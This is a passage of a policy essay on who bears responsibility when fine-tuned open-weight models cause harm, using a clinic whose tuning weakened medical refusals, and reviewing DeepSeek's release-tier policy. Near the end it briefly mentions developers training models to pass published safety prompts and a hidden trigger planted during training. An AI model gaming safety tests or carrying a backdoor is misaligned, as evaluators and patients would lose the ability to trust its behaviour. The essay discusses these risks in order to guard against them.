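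Buytaert is "firmly in the open-weights camp", but the essay sets out when a government should block a release. Officials would need clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with tools people already have, and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but expected one eventually.

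Under this principle, the clinic is responsible because it chose the tuning data, trained the model and put it in front of patients. That seems fair as far as it goes, because only the clinic could have tested the finished model, and testing would have taken little effort. If tuning had raised harmful compliance on medical requests from 5% to 25%, running about 50 suitable prompts through both the original and the tuned model would have given the clinic roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change. At a minute per answer, a pharmacist could have read all 100 answers in less than two hours.

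The clinic had control but didn't know what to do with it. Telling it afterwards that it was responsible wouldn't have helped the patient. Buytaert's own experience with Drupal suggests that the clinic needed a warning. When someone privately reports a security hole in Drupal, the project's security team prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory telling site owners to upgrade. The team can't force them to upgrade, but those who ignore the advisory have at least been warned. A model developer that learned that refusals disappear after medical tuning could warn integrators in the same way. Buytaert lists documentation among the things the developer controls, so a duty to warn fits the principle well.

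### Developers should carry most of it

After release, no one controls every copy of a model, which Buytaert calls the strongest argument for restricting release. Integrators also cannot repair some faults, such as dangerous knowledge. If only the developer can fix a problem, and only before release, it makes little sense to hold anyone else responsible or to wait.

Upstream developers are also fewer and richer than the companies downstream. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls concentrating regulation on upstream developers a sensible starting point, because they generally have the resources to reduce risks effectively. One regulator can monitor a few dozen developers, but not everyone who has ever tuned a model.

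The argument also supports a higher standard for open releases. Participants at a 2024 workshop run by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, suggested that open models should meet a higher bar than closed ones in pre-release tests, because developers can do less about misuse after release. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* adds that these tests can include tuning the model to behave as badly as possible, which approximates what someone will do once it is released.

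DeepSeek has partly done this. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company approves models separately for its online service and for weight release, so it may judge a model safe to offer online but too dangerous to publish. It will test every model whose weights it wants to release for all four risks, with the online service's filters removed, which is how integrators receive the model.

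The policy then sorts each model into one of three tiers. TechNode reports that DeepSeek does this separately for each risk area, so an average model can still be placed in the top tier for cyberattacks, for example.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Its standard safety assessment |
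| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis against its red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, recorded internally, and approval by its ethics committee |

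Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee must have at least seven members, from teams such as security, legal, policy and product, and may invite outside experts. If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek also requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that release them.

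One definite benefit for integrators is that DeepSeek's future model cards will have to state which risks it evaluated and why it published the model, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. This is more than most cards contain, and if DeepSeek also included results from unfiltered tests, integrators would have a realistic baseline.

DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews says it doesn't commit the company to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the most capable models. An integrator would therefore learn that a margin existed, but possibly not its size or the tests behind it. Outsiders also can't check the committee's decisions. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.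 Concordia AI, an outside organization, has assessed one DeepSeek model, but it also co-wrote the framework from which the policy takes its red-line categories, so the assessment and the policy aren't entirely separate checks.

Another weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other companies have released. If a rival publishes a stronger model after little testing, DeepSeek's next model may drop from L2 to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval, even though its capabilities haven't changed. This is partly reasonable, since a model adds little danger if people can already download a better one. But if several developers reasoned this way, one careless release would lower the standard for all of them.

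The policy would have done little for the clinic, because bad medical advice to a single patient isn't one of the four risks. Testing without filters also shows only how the original weights behave, and the clinic's problem began when it changed them. Developers can't test modified models before they exist, and Williams and colleagues accept that developers are unlikely to predict or prevent every risk from later modifications.

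A developer could fine-tune its own model on a few ordinary datasets, such as medical questions, legal documents and school maths, then publish how often it complied with harmful requests before and after. This would have taken a small part of the developer's testing budget, and the clinic would have known which refusals to check.

Too much responsibility could also make developers overcautious. Williams and colleagues warn that a rule of this kind might lead developers to forbid more modifications than necessary. A developer liable for everything integrators did with its weights would probably stop publishing them, and the clinic would have to send its patients' data to a closed service.

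### Integrators should answer for the risks they add

Williams and colleagues consider direct regulation of downstream developers, meaning anyone who modifies another organisation's model by tuning it, adding tools or other means. Their main reason is that rules for the original developer achieve little if a downstream developer can quickly undo the result. Downstream developers can raise the risk, sometimes by accident, by making the model more capable or weakening its safeguards. The danger is greater when the original model is highly capable or its weights are public.

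The paper's proposals are more cautious than this reasoning might suggest. It recommends that governments begin with voluntary guidance for developers and integrators, and that any rules for developers include some protection against later modifications. It also recommends that governments monitor integrators and be ready to impose targeted duties on those who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These duties might include testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. The paper focuses on the EU and the UK, and it doesn't cover companies that use a model without modifying it.

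The paper also acknowledges drawbacks. The many integrators range from individuals to large corporations, and no single set of rules would suit them all. Regulation tends to burden the smallest most, and they may give up useful projects. Many integrators also lack the access or information needed to find the risks they have created, so requiring them to find those risks might produce little except paperwork.

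The survey of model cards described earlier found 2,688 derivatives of four small models on a single hub. An official who reviewed one derivative per working day would need more than ten years to finish, and would still miss every model that a company had tuned privately.

A regulator would therefore have to be selective. A compute threshold would exempt the clinic, as would a rule limited to the most powerful models. A rule based on use, covering any tuned model that gives the public information about medicines, would include the clinic and leave out thousands of hobbyists. This is the better criterion for ordinary harm, because the damage a wrong answer can do depends much more on who receives it than on how much computing the tuning took.

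What the duty requires matters just as much. A test for new dangerous capabilities would have found nothing wrong with the clinic's model, because tuning had not given it any new information about poisons. Tuning had only made it more likely to disclose the information it already had. A useful rule would require the clinic to compare the original and tuned models on harmful and harmless requests from the product's own field. The harmful requests would take under two hours of a pharmacist's time, so it would be hard to call the comparison an excessive burden on a company that gives medical information to patients.

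Any such rule should also allow repairs without prior approval. If the clinic had to wait for official approval each time it tuned its model, it might put off restoring the model's refusals after finding the fault. It would be enough for the clinic to run the comparison, keep the results and show them to a regulator on request.

### Hubs and hosts should do more

Thousands of companies use open-weight models, but most of them download from a few hubs and rent computing power from a few hosts. A change at one hub or host can therefore reach more integrators than guidance documents can. Partnership on AI says that discussions of responsibility often overlook hubs and hosts, along with the companies that tune models and build applications. It warns that when so many companies are involved, some responsibilities can end up with no one.

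The organisation held its workshop with GitHub, a widely used site for sharing code, in April 2024, and drew up 15 ways to reduce the risks of open models. Some measures for hubs are simple, such as displaying developers' safety guidance more prominently and setting clear rules for the models they host. To deal with fake intimate images, for example, a developer can screen its training data, a hub can remove models tailored to making them, and an app can detect the images and let users report them. No single measure would be enough, because people can get around each one.

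A host can do more than a hub, because it runs the model. Partnership on AI notes that a host can monitor use much as the company that built the product can. It might notice that one customer's assistant has started answering questions that other versions of the same model refuse. It could also turn on a filter by default, so that customers would have to choose to remove it.

There are good reasons to limit what hosts and hubs are asked to do. Hosts that read their customers' conversations would remove one of the main attractions of open-weight models. A hub required to approve every upload would probably reject unusual but harmless ones, and people could move the dangerous ones elsewhere. The Partnership also distinguishes reckless use, where someone is careless or misinformed, from deliberate misuse. Better labels help with reckless use but do almost nothing about deliberate misuse.

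The clinic is a case of uninformed use, which hubs can help with when they distribute the tuned model. But this clinic downloaded the original model and tuned it on its own servers, so the hub never saw the tuned version, and no host was involved. If the clinic had downloaded a stranger's medical derivative instead, the hub could have displayed the name of the original model and the results of a standard refusal test on both. The gap would then have been visible before the clinic wrote any code.

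### A division that would have caught the fault

None of the four views protects the clinic's patients by itself, but a small duty for both the developer and the clinic would have been enough. The developer could have known that medical tuning weakens medical refusals, but it couldn't test the clinic's model. That left testing to the clinic, which could do it but didn't know what to look for.

| Who | Duty | What the clinic would have gained | Closest EU duty in December 2026 |
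| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Publish harmful-compliance and over-refusal rates by subject, before and after some ordinary tuning, with the test prompts | A warning, a ready-made test and a baseline | Documentation for integrators, with no refusal rates and an exemption for many open models |
| Integrator | Compare the original and tuned models on requests from its own field whenever a wrong answer could injure someone | Discovery of the fault before launch | Risk management for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
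| Hub | Show each derivative's parent model and test results, and say so if they are missing | A warning, if it had started from someone else's derivative | None of this kind |
| Host | Offer the same tests and a filter to every customer by default | A second check, if it hadn't run the model itself | None of this kind |

The developer's duty should come first, because the others depend on it. A hub can't show results that nobody has produced, and an integrator with no baseline may not realise that its model has changed. Developers might train their models to pass the published prompts, but they could reduce this problem by keeping part of each set private and replacing the public part with every release. They should also lose the open-source exemption for this duty alone, because a clinic with free access to a model's weights still can't tell from them how the model behaves after tuning.

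This division is meant for faults in ordinary products. It wouldn't stop someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals, because that person would also ignore any duty to test the result. For catastrophic harm, most of the responsibility has to stay with the developer who decides to release the weights. DeepSeek's separate approval for open release is therefore a good example for other developers, provided outsiders can check it.

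It also leaves open who pays for faults that no reasonable test would find, such as a hidden trigger planted during the original training. Under the new liability directive, an injured patient could claim from the clinic however careful it had been. The clinic might then try to recover the money from the developer. But DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that disclaims all liability, and other developers use similar terms. The disclaimer can't take away the patient's rights, but it could leave the clinic to pay the whole claim. Before building on a free model, an integrator should therefore ask its insurer whether the policy covers faults in the original weights.
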